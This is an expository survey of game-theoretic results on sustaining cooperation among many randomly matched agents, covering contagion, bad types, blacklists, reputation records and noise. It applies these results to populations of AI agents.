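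With the purchase payoffs, an agent that cheats earns 4 instead of 3 in each of about twelve rounds. Its payoff then falls towards 1 because most of its partners now defect too. If defection spreads at its average speed, cheating is unprofitable once δ exceeds roughly 0.92, compared with 1/3 for two agents that always meet each other. For a million agents the threshold is about 0.95. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) shows that, in general, (1 − δ) log N must be small, where N is the number of agents. Because log N grows slowly, agents do not need to be extraordinarily patient even in very large populations.

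It is harder to explain why an infected agent would carry out the punishment. A patient agent that meets a defector in the first round can infer that very few others are infected, so it may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the contagion. But if victims don't retaliate, the threat is not credible. Kandori's answer requires that agents lose so much by cooperating with a defector that nobody wants to risk it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

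Glenn Ellison removed this requirement in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). In one version of his solution, all agents see the same random number after each round, and some values trigger an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Shorter punishments make a healthy agent less afraid of starting a contagion, but they also give an infected agent less reason to slow one down. Ellison set the probability of an amnesty so that a healthy agent is only just willing to cooperate. An infected agent then strictly prefers to defect, because one more infection does less harm when others are already spreading defection.

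In the example with 10,000 agents, if δ is 0.99, this would mean an amnesty with a probability of about 7% per round, so a punishment would last 14 rounds on average. Agents can also do without the random number by treating rounds 1, 9, 17 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 10, 18 and so on as another, and letting a defection in one game affect only that game. Each of the eight games then has an effective discount factor of 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, which is just enough to deter cheating.

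Contagion is harder to start in the product-choice game than in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent that defects at least gains something immediately. A customer that meets a shirking firm in the first round knows that almost all other firms still make high effort, so it does best to buy the high-priced product again in the next round. Wolitzky describes a solution by Deb and González-Díaz that begins with a long phase when nobody reacts to a deviation. When customers are later supposed to punish, each can believe that the first deviation happened long ago and that many others have already seen a deviation.

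### One agent that always defects

Amnesties also limit the damage from rare mistakes, because the contagion that follows an accidental defection lasts only until the next amnesty. But mistakes must be rare in the population as a whole. If each of 10,000 agents makes one mistake in 10,000 deals, about one new contagion starts every round. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result does not cover this case.

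An agent that always defects is a more serious problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky quote Ellison's warning that one such player would defeat contagion strategies, and that in large populations the assumption that every player is rational may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible."

There are two reasons for this. Ellison's amnesties make a healthy agent just willing to cooperate when nobody else is infected. If one agent is permanently infected, a further infection makes less difference, and the healthy agent prefers to defect. Longer punishments could restore the incentive, but the fixed defector would set them off again after every amnesty. Pei adds a second reason, about beliefs. If defection starts only by accident, agents can expect nearly everyone to cooperate after an amnesty. But if some agents may be fixed defectors, an agent that has met many defections may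 conclude that such agents are common, and then an amnesty gives it no reason to cooperate.

*Observations on Cooperation* also finds that contagion strategies cannot sustain cooperation when a small fraction of agents is committed, and offers this as an explanation for why randomly matched people in laboratory experiments did not follow them. The experiments alone cannot establish that explanation, because the subjects may instead have failed to coordinate on such an elaborate strategy.

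### How noticeable is one more defector?

When contagion fails in a large anonymous population, no other strategy works either, as Sugaya and Wolitzky proved under fairly weak conditions. In their model, each of N agents is either rational or a bad type that defects in every round. All agents know the prior, which is symmetric across agents, and an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others take each action. Random matching between anonymous agents meets this payoff condition because an agent does not know whom it will face, so its cooperation benefits all the others equally on average.

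The proof depends on how easily the population could notice a rational agent copying the bad type. Suppose each of 10,000 agents is independently bad with probability 1%. A rational agent expects about 100 bad agents among the rest, but 90 or 110 would not be surprising. If it always defects, the others face one more fixed defector, for example 101 instead of 100.

Let q(n) be the probability, from a rational agent's point of view, that exactly n of the others are bad. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare this distribution with the same distribution shifted up by one. Their measure of the difference is the total variation distance,

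Δ = the largest value of |Σ (q(n) − q(n − 1))| over all sets of values of n.

Δ is the most that one agent could change the probability of punishment by copying the bad type, if the population counted its fixed defectors perfectly and punished everyone whenever the count fell in some chosen set. In the example, the most sensitive rule is to punish if there are more than 100 fixed defectors. Under this rule, the population would punish about 47% of the time if every rational agent behaved well and about 51% of the time if one of them copied the bad type, so Δ is about 4 percentage points.

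A population has a smooth distribution of bad types if Δ approaches zero as N grows. Pei's *Lecture 17* (2023) shows that when types are independent, Δ is the probability of the most likely number of bad agents. This probability shrinks as N grows because the range of plausible numbers widens, so any fixed chance of being bad, however small, gives a smooth distribution.

Smoothness depends on uncertainty about the number of bad agents. If everyone knew that exactly 100 agents were bad, a count of 101 would prove that a rational agent had deviated, and Δ would be 1. Δ would also be 1 if everyone knew that the number of bad agents was even, though Sugaya and Wolitzky call this example rather artificial.

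### Why rational agents defect too

The theorem also requires the bad type's action to be pairwise dominant, meaning that whenever one agent takes it and another does not, the first earns more by at least some amount c. Defection has this property in the prisoner's dilemma with anonymous matching, because a defector and a cooperator face almost the same mix of partners and the defector earns more from each.

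With all payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the proof runs as follows:

1. If a rational agent defects in every round, the others cannot distinguish it from a bad type. With n bad agents among the others, it earns exactly what a bad type earns in equilibrium when the population contains n + 1 of them.
2. On average, this is almost what bad types earn anyway. Shifting the number of bad agents by one changes the average of any payoff between 0 and 1 by at most Δ.
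3. In equilibrium, a rational agent cannot gain by copying the bad type. Rational agents must therefore earn at least as much as bad types, less Δ.
4. Whenever a rational agent cooperates, a bad type earns at least c more than it does. If rational agents cooperate in a share γ of rounds (weighted by the discount factor), bad types earn at least γc more in total.
5. Steps 3 and 4 are compatible only if γc is at most Δ. A small correction covers the case in which there are no bad agents to compare with, and the result is γ ≤ Δ(1 + c)/c.

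The share of rounds in which rational agents cooperate approaches zero as Δ approaches zero. This holds in every Nash equilibrium, so the result is an anti-folk theorem.

Patience does not help, because the bound does not contain δ. The proof compares a lifetime of equilibrium play with a lifetime of defection, and a higher δ does not change that comparison. Better monitoring does not help either. The theorem holds even if agents have a complete public log of every agent's past actions, as long as they must act before they know whom they are facing. Under that condition they can punish only everyone or nobody, and whether they punish everyone depends on a count that one agent hardly affects.

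In the Fudenberg–Levine argument, a rational player also copies a commitment type, but there a firm that keeps exerting high effort eventually changes how customers treat it. In a large anonymous population, an agent that copies a bad type barely changes how others treat it, so it has no reason to cooperate instead.

Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the theorem to populations that also contain agents committed to other strategies, such as tit for tat. Rational agents still nearly always defect if the number of bad types remains hard to predict, although the committed agents may cooperate, which slightly raises average welfare. In the two-party models, by contrast, a 1% chance of a good commitment type could sustain cooperation.

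### How much cooperation can survive

The theorem also limits total welfare in populations of a given size. Suppose we scale payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + G, and a lone cooperator gets −L. If G = L = 1, the four payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1. On the theorem's scale from 0 to 1, they become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

In any equilibrium, average welfare can differ from that of universal defection by at most

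(1 − z) × b × (1 + c)/c × Δ.

Here z is the probability that an agent is bad, and b is the largest effect on total payoffs when one agent stops defecting. With G = L = 1, an agent that switches to cooperation loses 1 and gives its partner 2, for a net gain of 1, so b is 1/3 on the theorem's scale. A defector outearns a cooperator by 1, so c is also about 1/3. For 10,000 agents, of whom each is bad with probability 1%, the bound is

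0.99 × 1/3 × 4 × 0.040 = 0.053.

Universal cooperation would raise average welfare from 1/3 to 2/3, so at most 16% of that gain is achievable. For the purchase game, where G and L are both 1/2, the same calculation gives 20%.

An earlier version of the work, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), gives a tighter bound for the prisoner's dilemma. Rational agents' average payoff is at most Δ(1 + G)/min(G, L) times the payoff from mutual cooperation, or 2Δ times that payoff in this example.

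| Agents | Expected number of bad agents | Δ | Most of the gain that can survive, general bound | Tighter bound for rational agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | no limit | 74% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 50% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 16% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 1.6% | 0.8% |

For 100 agents, the general formula gives a limit of 0.48, which is more than the entire gain of 1/3, so it rules nothing out. The limits tighten with the square root of the population, so the limit for a population 100 times as large is a tenth as high. They also depend more on the expected number of bad agents than on their share. A million agents that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being bad would face about the same limit as 10,000 agents that each have a 1% chance.

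These are upper limits, and actual equilibria may do worse. With contagion strategies and very patient agents, one bad type destroys all cooperation. A rational agent's expected share of the gain therefore equals the probability that all the others are rational, which is 37% in a group of 100 and practically zero in a group of 10,000.

Smaller groups may therefore do better, although their members give up trades with anyone outside the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the gains from trade rise in proportion to group size, the best size is on the order of 1 divided by the probability that an agent is bad. With contagion strategies and a probability of 1%, that is about 100 agents. Even patient agents therefore have a reason to trade in small circles. The more familiar explanation is that agents are too impatient to cooperate with partners they rarely meet, which implies that sufficiently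 patient agents would not need small circles.

The theorem assumes random matching, but it still holds if some pairs meet more often than others, provided that the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest meeting probabilities is less than 1 + G. With G = 1, the most frequent pair can be up to 1.41 times as likely to meet as the least frequent one. Agents that deal mainly with a few regular partners are well outside this range.

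The bad types do not have to be hostile either. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply a version of the argument to firms that try to keep prices high by restricting output. The "bad" firms do not realise that the others are colluding, so they produce the competitive quantity. As the number of firms grows, the industry's total profit falls to zero. Similarly, a software agent that has never learned of a cooperative convention could have the same effect on a population as a saboteur.

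### Agents that run the same model

The examples above assume that one agent's type reveals nothing about another's. That may be wrong for AI agents, since thousands can run on the same model. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not discuss this case, but their smoothness condition has a direct implication for it.

Suppose all 10,000 agents run one model, and a flaw that makes an agent always defect is present in either all of them or none. The probability of the flaw is 1%, as before. A rational agent knows that all the others are rational because they share its model. If it copies the bad type, the number of agents that always defect rises from zero to one, and a count of one could not otherwise occur. So Δ is 1, and the theorem no longer rules out cooperation. Contagion strategies could sustain cooperation, because there would be no isolated fixed defector to trigger them.

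Such a population could keep the whole gain from cooperation with probability 99%, and would lose everything at once with probability 1%. The average is far better than the 16% limit for independent agents, but if the loss occurs, no rational agents are left to contain it.

A mixture of models can have a similar effect. If there are ten models with 1,000 agents each, and each model's agents are either all sound or all flawed, the number of bad agents is always a multiple of 1,000. So if 1,001 agents defect, some agent must have deviated on its own. This resembles the artificial example with an even number of bad types, but here the pattern comes from how the agents were built. The population would still need a way to count defectors this precisely.

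This exception to the theorem requires types to be almost perfectly correlated, and sharing a model may not be enough to achieve that. Operators give their agents different instructions and tools, and some operators may want their agents to cheat. If the shared model is sound but each operator independently turns its agent into a fixed defector with probability 1%, Δ is back to 4%. More generally, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their condition holds when types are independent given some common factor. For example, a model update might raise every agent's chance of being bad from 0.5% to 2%. This would correlate the agents' types, but the number of bad agents would remain hard to predict whether or not the update happened.

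Δ is close to 1 only if the expected number of agents that go bad independently is well below one in the whole population. With 10,000 agents, each agent's probability of going bad must be far below 1 in 10,000. Developers can test a model for flaws that all its copies share, but such tests do not show how many operators will misuse their copies.

### Rewards, fines and identifiable agents

Wolitzky considers anonymous matching more a theoretical benchmark than a realistic model, because most people can recognise and remember their partners. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) therefore let an agent reward or punish a particular other agent, although the roles in the game must still be symmetric.

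Defection is often no longer pairwise dominant in such games, because a cooperator may earn more than a defector if others reward it generously enough. Sugaya and Wolitzky replace pairwise dominance with a weaker condition. An action is population dominant if anyone who takes it earns more than the population average, by at least a constant c times the share of agents who take other actions. No punishment can therefore push an agent who takes this action below the average. If bad types always take it and the number of bad types is smoothly distributed, the anti-folk theorem holds again.

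The condition explains why voluntary rewards fail to support a public good. Suppose 100 agents can each work, at a cost of 1, to produce a benefit of 3 that the other 99 share equally. If 90 of them work, each worker nets 1.7 and each shirker gets 2.7. The agents can see who works and send money to the workers.

But bad types neither work nor pay, so payments only move money among the other agents and cannot raise the workers' average. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, a one-cent fee on each dollar paid lowers that average slightly. An agent that shirks and pays nobody therefore still earns more than the average worker. The others could threaten to stop working, but that would hurt them as much as the shirker. By the same reasoning as before, almost everyone ends up shirking and paying nothing.

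Involuntary fines can solve this problem. If the population could take 2 from each shirker, a shirker would be left with 0.7 and a worker would still have at least 1.7. Rational agents would then prefer to distinguish themselves from the bad types by working. A security deposit that an agent forfeits when it cheats could serve as such a fine, but only if an agent without a deposit cannot enjoy the benefits. Otherwise a bad agent would refuse to make a deposit.

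Rewards can also work if they come from outside the group. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a population of agents who may work and a separate population of principals who may pay them. If each principal might be a bad type that never pays, almost no principal pays and almost no agent works in a large population. If the agents know that the principals are rational, or if there is a single rational principal with enough money, there is an equilibrium in which every rational agent works and is paid. A marketplace operator that reliably pays for good work could fill this role for software agents, but the agents would have to trust the operator.

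An ordinary purchase between identifiable agents does not have the free-rider problem of a public good. The other agents can refuse to deal with a known cheat while they continue to trade with one another, which leaves the cheat below the average. This changes if cooperation also benefits bystanders. Suppose an agent that cooperates pays a cost C, gives its partner B, and gives each of the other N − 2 agents a benefit X. Average welfare then rises by

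(B − C + (N − 2)X) / N,

while a bystander that never cooperates gains X. The bystander gains more than the average agent exactly when X is greater than (B − C)/2. In the purchase game, C is 1 and B is 3, so the threshold is 1. Below it, patient agents can sustain cooperation among all the rational types, provided that everyone sees every action. Above it, refusing to deal with a defector is too weak a punishment, because the defector still receives the benefits that others create for bystanders. In a large population, nearly everyone then defects.

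Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse, a folk theorem for games that may contain bad types. It covers outcomes in which rational agents expect to earn more than they would by copying the bad type, and more than the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. If agents are patient enough and see every action, they can come arbitrarily close to any such outcome in equilibrium. In the first round, every rational agent takes an action that a bad type would never take. From then on everybody knows who is rational, and the rational agents can reward and punish one another as in the ordinary folk theorem. A rational agent has no reason to hide its type, because by assumption it would earn less if others took it for a bad one.

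When the bad type's action is not population dominant, even in a slightly generalised sense, some way of playing leaves rational agents better off than bad ones. Patient agents can sustain it if it also gives each rational agent more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Population dominance therefore comes close to determining exactly which populations can cooperate despite bad types.

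Unlike the anti-folk theorem, the converse requires every agent to see every action. Agents that see only their own deals must find out who the defectors are, for instance by exchanging blacklists, and a defector can keep finding willing partners until they do.

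## Theory for identifiable agents: records, blacklists and gossip

Agents can keep a blacklist only if they can tell one another apart. AI agents often can, since a partner usually has an account or key that can be recorded. If two agents trade with each other often, being able to identify each other is enough for cooperation, because each can play grim trigger against the other and ignore everyone else. But in a large market, an agent may trade often and rarely meet the same partner twice. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, analysed this case using a model in which N agents meet in random pairs every round to play the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent sees and remembers who its partner is, and each is independently a bad type with a small fixed probability.

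### Why actions carry too little information

Suppose 10,000 agents play the purchase game with δ = 0.999, so that each expects about 1,000 more rounds. Any two agents meet once in 9,999 rounds on average. A seller that cheats a buyer gains 1 immediately and, if only that buyer retaliates, loses 2 each time they meet again. The seller expects only about 0.1 further meetings with this buyer, so it loses about 0.2 on average from retaliation, which is less than it gains by cheating.

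| Agents (δ = 0.999) | Average loss if only the victim retaliates | (1 − δ)N | (1 − δ) log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.014 |

The quantity (1 − δ)N measures the time between two meetings of the same pair relative to the agents' horizon of 1/(1 − δ) rounds. When it is large, other agents must also treat the cheat worse. They need to know who cheated, because collective punishment fails when there are bad types, as in the anonymous populations above.

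Without talk, an agent can learn about strangers only from how its partners act, and a choice between cooperating and defecting carries one bit. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a limit on what a few bits can reveal about many agents. Suppose an observer sees k bits in total. Call an agent's impact the amount by which the probabilities of what the observer sees change if that agent is bad instead of rational. The impacts of all N agents add up to at most

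√(kN / ε),

where ε is the probability that an agent is bad (or that it is rational, if that is smaller).

Suppose, for example, that N = 10,000 agents vote and the observer learns only which side won. A single vote decides the result with a probability of roughly 1/√N, or 1 in 100. With 100 bits, the observer could learn the majority in each of 100 groups of 100 agents, and a single vote would decide its group's result about 1 time in 10. To learn much about each agent, the observer needs roughly N bits. At one bit per round, that takes on the order of 10,000 rounds, and a punishment that distant does little to deter an agent with a horizon of 1,000 rounds.

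Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that if (1 − δ)N grows without limit, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium falls to that of universal defection. This holds even if all agents know who met whom in every past round. An earlier version of the work proved this only when (1 − δ)√N grows without limit, which requires much larger populations.

The theorem describes a limit, so a value of 10 for (1 − δ)N does not by itself rule out cooperation. If 1% of agents are bad, the inequality in the proof places no restriction on cooperation in the purchase game until (1 − δ)N reaches about 1,800. The inequality shows that rational agents cooperate in at most 10% of rounds only when (1 − δ)N reaches about 180,000. With δ = 0.999, these values correspond to 1.8 million and 180 million agents. Cooperation may well fail in much smaller populations, since the proof uses loose estimates. If (1 − δ)N instead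 tends to zero, pairs meet often enough to cooperate without help from third parties.

### Blacklists

Suppose that partners can talk before they act. One message can name many cheats, and each agent that hears it can pass it on at its next meeting. News therefore spreads like a contagion of defection and reaches everyone in a time proportional to log N. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation is possible whenever (1 − δ) log N tends to zero. In the example, this quantity is about 0.009. The result is again about a limit, but it suggests that news travels very fast compared with the agents' horizon. Word of mouth cannot spread news much faster than this, because at most 2ᵗ agents can know of a defection after t rounds. If (1 − δ) log N grows without limit, agents always defect even if they can talk.

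The simplest strategy that achieves cooperation uses blacklists:

1. Every agent starts with an empty list.
2. When two agents meet, each tells the other which agents are on its list.
3. A rational agent defects if its partner is on its own list and cooperates otherwise.
4. Afterwards, it adds the names it heard to its list, and it adds its partner if the partner defected.

Among 10,000 agents, a cheat's name reaches nearly everyone in about 16 rounds, even if the cheat never passes it on. A seller that starts cheating in the purchase game therefore gains about 12 before the others shut it out, and then loses nearly 2,000 at δ = 0.999. Unlike in a contagion, the other agents keep trading with one another. If 1% of agents are bad, a rational agent has about a one in eight chance of meeting a bad agent before the lists are complete.

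These strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, so an agent could still gain a tiny amount by deviating. One problem is that punishing a cheat is itself a defection, so the cheat can blacklist the punisher. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest blacklisting only agents that defected while their partner cooperated.

The more serious problem arises if an agent meets so many defectors that it believes only one other agent is rational. When those two meet, each does better by defecting, because they will not meet again for about 10,000 rounds. This is extremely unlikely, so the possible gain is tiny. But the agents cannot simply agree to stop cooperating when few of them are rational. Each would have to guess whether its partner thinks rational agents are scarce, and what the partner thinks it believes. Cooperation could then unravel even if no agent thinks rational agents are scarce.

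### What the exact construction adds

Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, with much more complicated strategies. As in their folk theorem for fully observed actions, rational agents reveal themselves by cooperating in the first round. They then defect while they pool what they saw, and resume cooperating only if enough agents cooperated in the first round. An agent that fails to hear the result may defect without punishment, because the others can later establish that it had not heard, and this prevents the unravelling.

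The strategies also give agents a reason to report honestly. Each piece of news lists the agents that passed it on, and an agent trusts news about a suspect only if the suspect is not on the list. Both partners in a deal saw what happened, so neither can falsify the account alone. Play then proceeds in long blocks, with agent 1 deciding whether agent 2 will do well or badly in the next block, agent 2 deciding this for agent 3, and so on. An agent's own payoff does not depend on its decision, so it gains nothing by lying or by sparing a cheat.

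Sugaya and Wolitzky warn against taking these strategies as a literal description of behaviour. Software could do the bookkeeping more easily than people, but all the agents would first have to adopt the same elaborate protocol.

### Long messages and honest ones

Sugaya and Wolitzky show that even when agents can talk, cooperation fails if the number of bits per message is too small compared with (1 − δ)N. They interpret this to mean that messages must be able to carry a one-bit verdict on each member of a sizeable part of the population. Agents therefore need gossip about individuals, and a general warning that some agents cheat would not be enough. Software can easily meet this requirement, since one bit for each of a million agents takes up 125 kilobytes. Agents can also hide messages in their actions, as bidders in American spectrum auctions did in the 1990s when they exchanged information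 through the last digits of their bids.

It is harder to ensure that the messages are true. The bad types in these models never cooperate, but they are selfish, not malevolent, and with simple blacklists they even pass on their lists truthfully. Sugaya and Wolitzky do not prove their results for agents that lie to harm others, and they describe malicious reporting as poorly understood. Simple blacklists look especially vulnerable to malicious reports, because a false accusation spreads as fast as a true one and could exclude an honest agent within about 16 rounds. Experiments with gossiping language models can test this directly.

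Selfish agents may also lack a reason to report honestly. In *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, Ali and Miller (2021) find that if both sides of a trade are tempted to cheat, traders have an interest in reporting cheats truthfully only when the volume of trade is low. This limit disappears if only one side is tempted. They therefore see large gains from having one side move first or from using outside enforcement to guarantee that it cooperates. x402 payments have this structure because the buyer moves first.

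Deb (2020), in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility*, shows that sufficiently patient agents can sustain cooperation if they announce a name before each deal, even though nobody can verify it. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, by contrast, identities are reliable, and agents use messages to spread news about one another.

### What a record must show

Word of mouth becomes too slow in extremely large populations, but a platform can attach a record to each agent instead. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky asked what such a record must contain in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021). A first-order record depends only on the agent's own past actions, while a second-order record also includes what its partners did to it. Their example of a first-order system is eBay, where users cannot see how a partner's past partners behaved, and their example of a second-order system is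 Airbnb.

With payoffs scaled as before, G is the gain from defecting against a cooperator and L is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are 1/2 in the purchase game.

First-order records fail in the purchase game. Whether its partner cooperates or defects, an agent gains 1/2 by defecting, and defection has the same effect on its record. An agent that strictly prefers to cooperate with cooperators must therefore prefer to cooperate with defectors too. So each agent treats all partners alike, and a good record doesn't earn an agent better treatment. Clark and colleagues prove that when G is at least L, the only strict equilibrium (one in which every agent strictly prefers its prescribed action) is for everyone to always defect.

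Second-order records solve this problem for every prisoner's dilemma, provided that agents stay long enough and recording errors are rare. Agents start in good standing and cooperate with others in good standing. An agent loses its standing if it defects against a cooperator, but not if both sides defect. Agents in bad standing always defect, so a partner's recorded defection is evidence that the agent was right to defect too, and the record doesn't need to include the partner's own record. Agents can regain good standing after a set number of mutual defections, which limits the damage from errors.

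First-order records can work if an agent loses more by cooperating with a defector (L) than it gains by defecting against a cooperator (G). The agent may then accept a mark on its record to protect itself from a defector, but not to exploit a cooperator. For example, if the lone cooperator in the purchase game got −1 instead of 0, L would be 1 and full cooperation would become possible.

When G is 1 or more, Clark and colleagues find that L must exceed G + G², so a game with G = 1.5 needs an L above 3.75. These results require the equilibrium to be "coordination-proof", meaning that two partners never settle on an outcome if another equilibrium of their encounter would be better for both. Cooperation at such high values of G also depends on some agents cooperating even with known defectors. These agents are close to the limit of defections that others will tolerate, so they accept a loss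 rather than defect again. Their cooperation keeps the number of permanent defectors low.

Letting agents refuse a deal is simpler. A refusal punishes a known cheat, but nobody gains by refusing to deal with a cooperator. First-order records can then support cooperation for any G and L, as long as they distinguish refusals from defections. A registry that recorded only whether each job was completed would lose this advantage.

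### Noise and small stakes

Honest deals can also fail, for instance because a server crashes or a task is harder than expected. *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) models deals that succeed with probability p when both agents cooperate and always fail when anyone defects. Future partners see an agent's successes and failures but not who was at fault.

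The best coordination-proof strategy is a tolerant form of contagion. After a failure, an agent becomes a permanent defector with a probability just high enough to deter cheating. A cooperator that meets a defector also defects, so the deal fails and the failure goes on its own record. Bad luck can thus ruin agents that had no part in the original failure. If agents stay long enough, the share μ of agents that still cooperate is

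μ = (1 + G)/2 + √( ((1 + G)/2)² − G/p ),

and the community keeps a share μ² of the gain from cooperation, because both partners must be cooperators. If the expression under the root is negative, nobody cooperates. Two agents that always deal with each other can keep 1 − G(1 − p)/p of the gain.

| Honest deals that succeed | Community, G = 1/2 | Community that allows refusals, G = 1/2 | Fixed pair, G = 1/2 | Community, G = 1/10 |
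|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 88% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 69% | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| 85% | 0% | 83% | 91% | 96% |

In the purchase game, where G is 1/2, cooperation in the community collapses once more than one in nine honest deals fails. A fixed pair loses much less. Letting agents refuse deals also helps greatly, because an agent that turns down a defector does not add a failure to its own record.

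The last column shows why Fudenberg and Wolitzky think communities are best suited to low-stakes dealings. They assume, as is standard, that higher stakes increase the temptation to cheat relative to the gains from cooperation, though they know of no direct evidence for this. If the assumption is true, an agent might buy small data sets on an open market but give large contracts to a regular partner. The comparison also depends on coordination-proofness, because without that restriction a community can match a fixed pair in some cases.

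### When bad types help

Bad types can also make cooperation easier to sustain, unlike in the models above. In Ghosh and Ray (1996), *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, agents know nothing about a new partner's past, but two partners can choose to stay together. Some agents are myopic (they care only about the present). New partners first test each other, and they cooperate fully if the test succeeds. The myopic agents make this possible because the risk of meeting one discourages the others from looking for a new partner.

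A simplified version of the purchase game, without the test, shows how this works. Suppose a share π of the agents looking for a partner always defect. An agent that cheats each new partner and then leaves gets 4 from a cooperator and 1 from a defector, or 4 − 3π on average. A lasting honest partnership gives each partner 3 per round. If there were no defectors, cheating this way would yield 4 per round and cooperation would collapse. If at least a third of the agents looking for partners are defectors, a patient agent does no better by cheating. The share of defectors in the whole population can be much lower, since cooperators leave the pool when they pair up.

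In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin find that even a very small share of committed agents can help by making records informative. Each agent privately sees a few of its partner's past actions. If some agents are committed to defecting often, a past defection suggests that the partner may defect again. When L is greater than G, defecting is more attractive against a likely defector, so agents punish partners with bad records out of self-interest.

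In their example, G is 1, L is 3 and each agent sees two of its partner's past actions. A few committed agents defect half the time. All the others cooperate if they see no defections and defect if they see two, and a sixth of them also defect if they see one. Suppose an agent sees one defection. The probability that its partner is a committed agent is 1/3, so the partner will defect with probability 1/6. The agent then gains

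1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 1 = 4/3

by defecting. But on average two future partners will see this defection, a sixth of them will defect because of it, and each such defection costs the agent 4. The expected loss is also 4/3, so the agent is willing to do either. Heller and Mohlin prove that this pattern is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation if agents react only to what they see of their partner's past.

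They also compare what agents might see of each sampled deal, assuming that they see at least two.

| What an agent sees of its partner's past deals | When full cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | G < L |
| Whether both sides cooperated | G < (1 + L)/2 |
| Both sides' actions | G < (1 + L)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only if the other side cooperated | Always |

The last row shows that hiding some information can help cooperation. If a record omits what an agent did to defectors, the agent can punish them without harming its own reputation. The purchase game meets the conditions in the second and third rows. It is on the border of the first row's condition, where cooperation is possible but a small group of defectors could undermine it.

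The third row seems to contradict Clark and colleagues' finding that records of both sides' actions always suffice, but the two models give agents different information. In Clark and colleagues' model, both partners see the same two records, so a punisher and its target both know that they should defect. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents sample privately, so the target may not know that its partner has seen a defection. It then cooperates, and the punisher's record shows a defection against a cooperator. If G is large, punishment must be frequent to deter cheating, so most such defections come from ordinary agents punishing others and are weak evidence that an agent is bad.

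These findings do not contradict the impossibility theorems, because their assumptions differ. In anonymous populations, agents must act before they know anything about their partner. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model without talk, agents know who their partner is but usually nothing about its past. In both cases, an agent that copies a bad type escapes most of the punishment. Ghosh and Ray's agents can punish a cheat by ending the relationship, and Heller and Mohlin's can see part of a stranger's history. Once agents can direct punishment at individuals, bad types can strengthen the incentive to cooperate, either because replacing a partner is risky or because a bad record is a real warning. Even then, Heller and Mohlin find that committed agents destroy cooperation when G exceeds L and agents see only their partner's actions.

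### Records that agents can edit

In the models so far, agents could not change their own records. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, lets an agent erase the mark left by any deal, much as a restaurant might pay a customer to withdraw a bad review. Agents can earn good marks only by cooperating, and their partners cannot see how many deals they have made. Pei proves that sufficiently long-lived agents still almost always defect in every equilibrium, however patient they are.

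The proof separates two things that δ has stood for so far, an agent's patience and its chance of remaining in the market:

1. An agent can always defect and erase the result, so the value of its record never has to fall.
2. In the purchase game, cooperation costs 1 compared with defection. An agent therefore cooperates only if this raises the value of its future by at least 1.
3. Payoffs range from 0 to 4, so the value of its future can rise by at most 4/(1 − δ) in total. Here δ combines patience and survival. This limits how many times the agent will ever cooperate.
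4. If it stays in the market much longer than that, it spends most of its life with a record that it has no reason to improve.

Suppose an agent values the next round at 99% of the current one, before accounting for the risk that it leaves the market. If agents last 10,000 rounds on average, each cooperates at most about 390 times, or in 4% of rounds. If they last 1,000 rounds on average, the limit is 36% of rounds, and if they last 100, the limit has no effect.

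Agents that leave the market very soon have no reason to cooperate either, but Pei finds that some cooperation is possible at intermediate lifespans if G is greater than L. New agents cooperate with established ones to earn a good mark, and established agents defect against everyone. With unedited first-order records, cooperation required the opposite, that L be greater than G. Pei also shows that when L is at least G, as in the purchase game, editable first-order records support no cooperation in any equilibrium that survives small private variations in payoffs.

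The results still hold if erasing a mark has a small cost, or if agents instead choose which marks to show each partner. Some evidence suggests that records on real platforms are incomplete in this way. Pei cites a study in which only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found many more dissatisfied customers.

The theorem requires that an erased deal leave no trace. If a record also shows how many deals an agent has made, or when each took place, buyers can notice the gaps. A public ledger of payments could provide this count for AI agents, if buyers can match each payment to a deal and treat a missing review as a bad sign.

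## Theory for agents with unknown goals: inference and worst-case guarantees

An agent can learn from records and gossip what a stranger has done but not what it wants, so it may not know how the stranger will behave when the terms change. The equilibrium models above mostly assume that everyone knows which types are possible and how likely each one is. A developer who controls one agent on an open market usually knows neither. The agent can estimate the stranger's type from its behaviour and act on the probabilities, or it can choose a strategy that limits its own losses whatever the stranger does.

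### Type-based reasoning

Learning a model of each new partner from scratch takes many observations. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, describes a faster method called type-based reasoning. The agent assumes that its partner has one of several known types and looks for the one that best fits the partner's behaviour. A type can be any program that takes the history of play and returns a probability for each possible next action. Experts can write these programs by hand, or software can extract them from past data. Type-based reasoning goes back to John Harsanyi's 1967 work on games in which players have private information.

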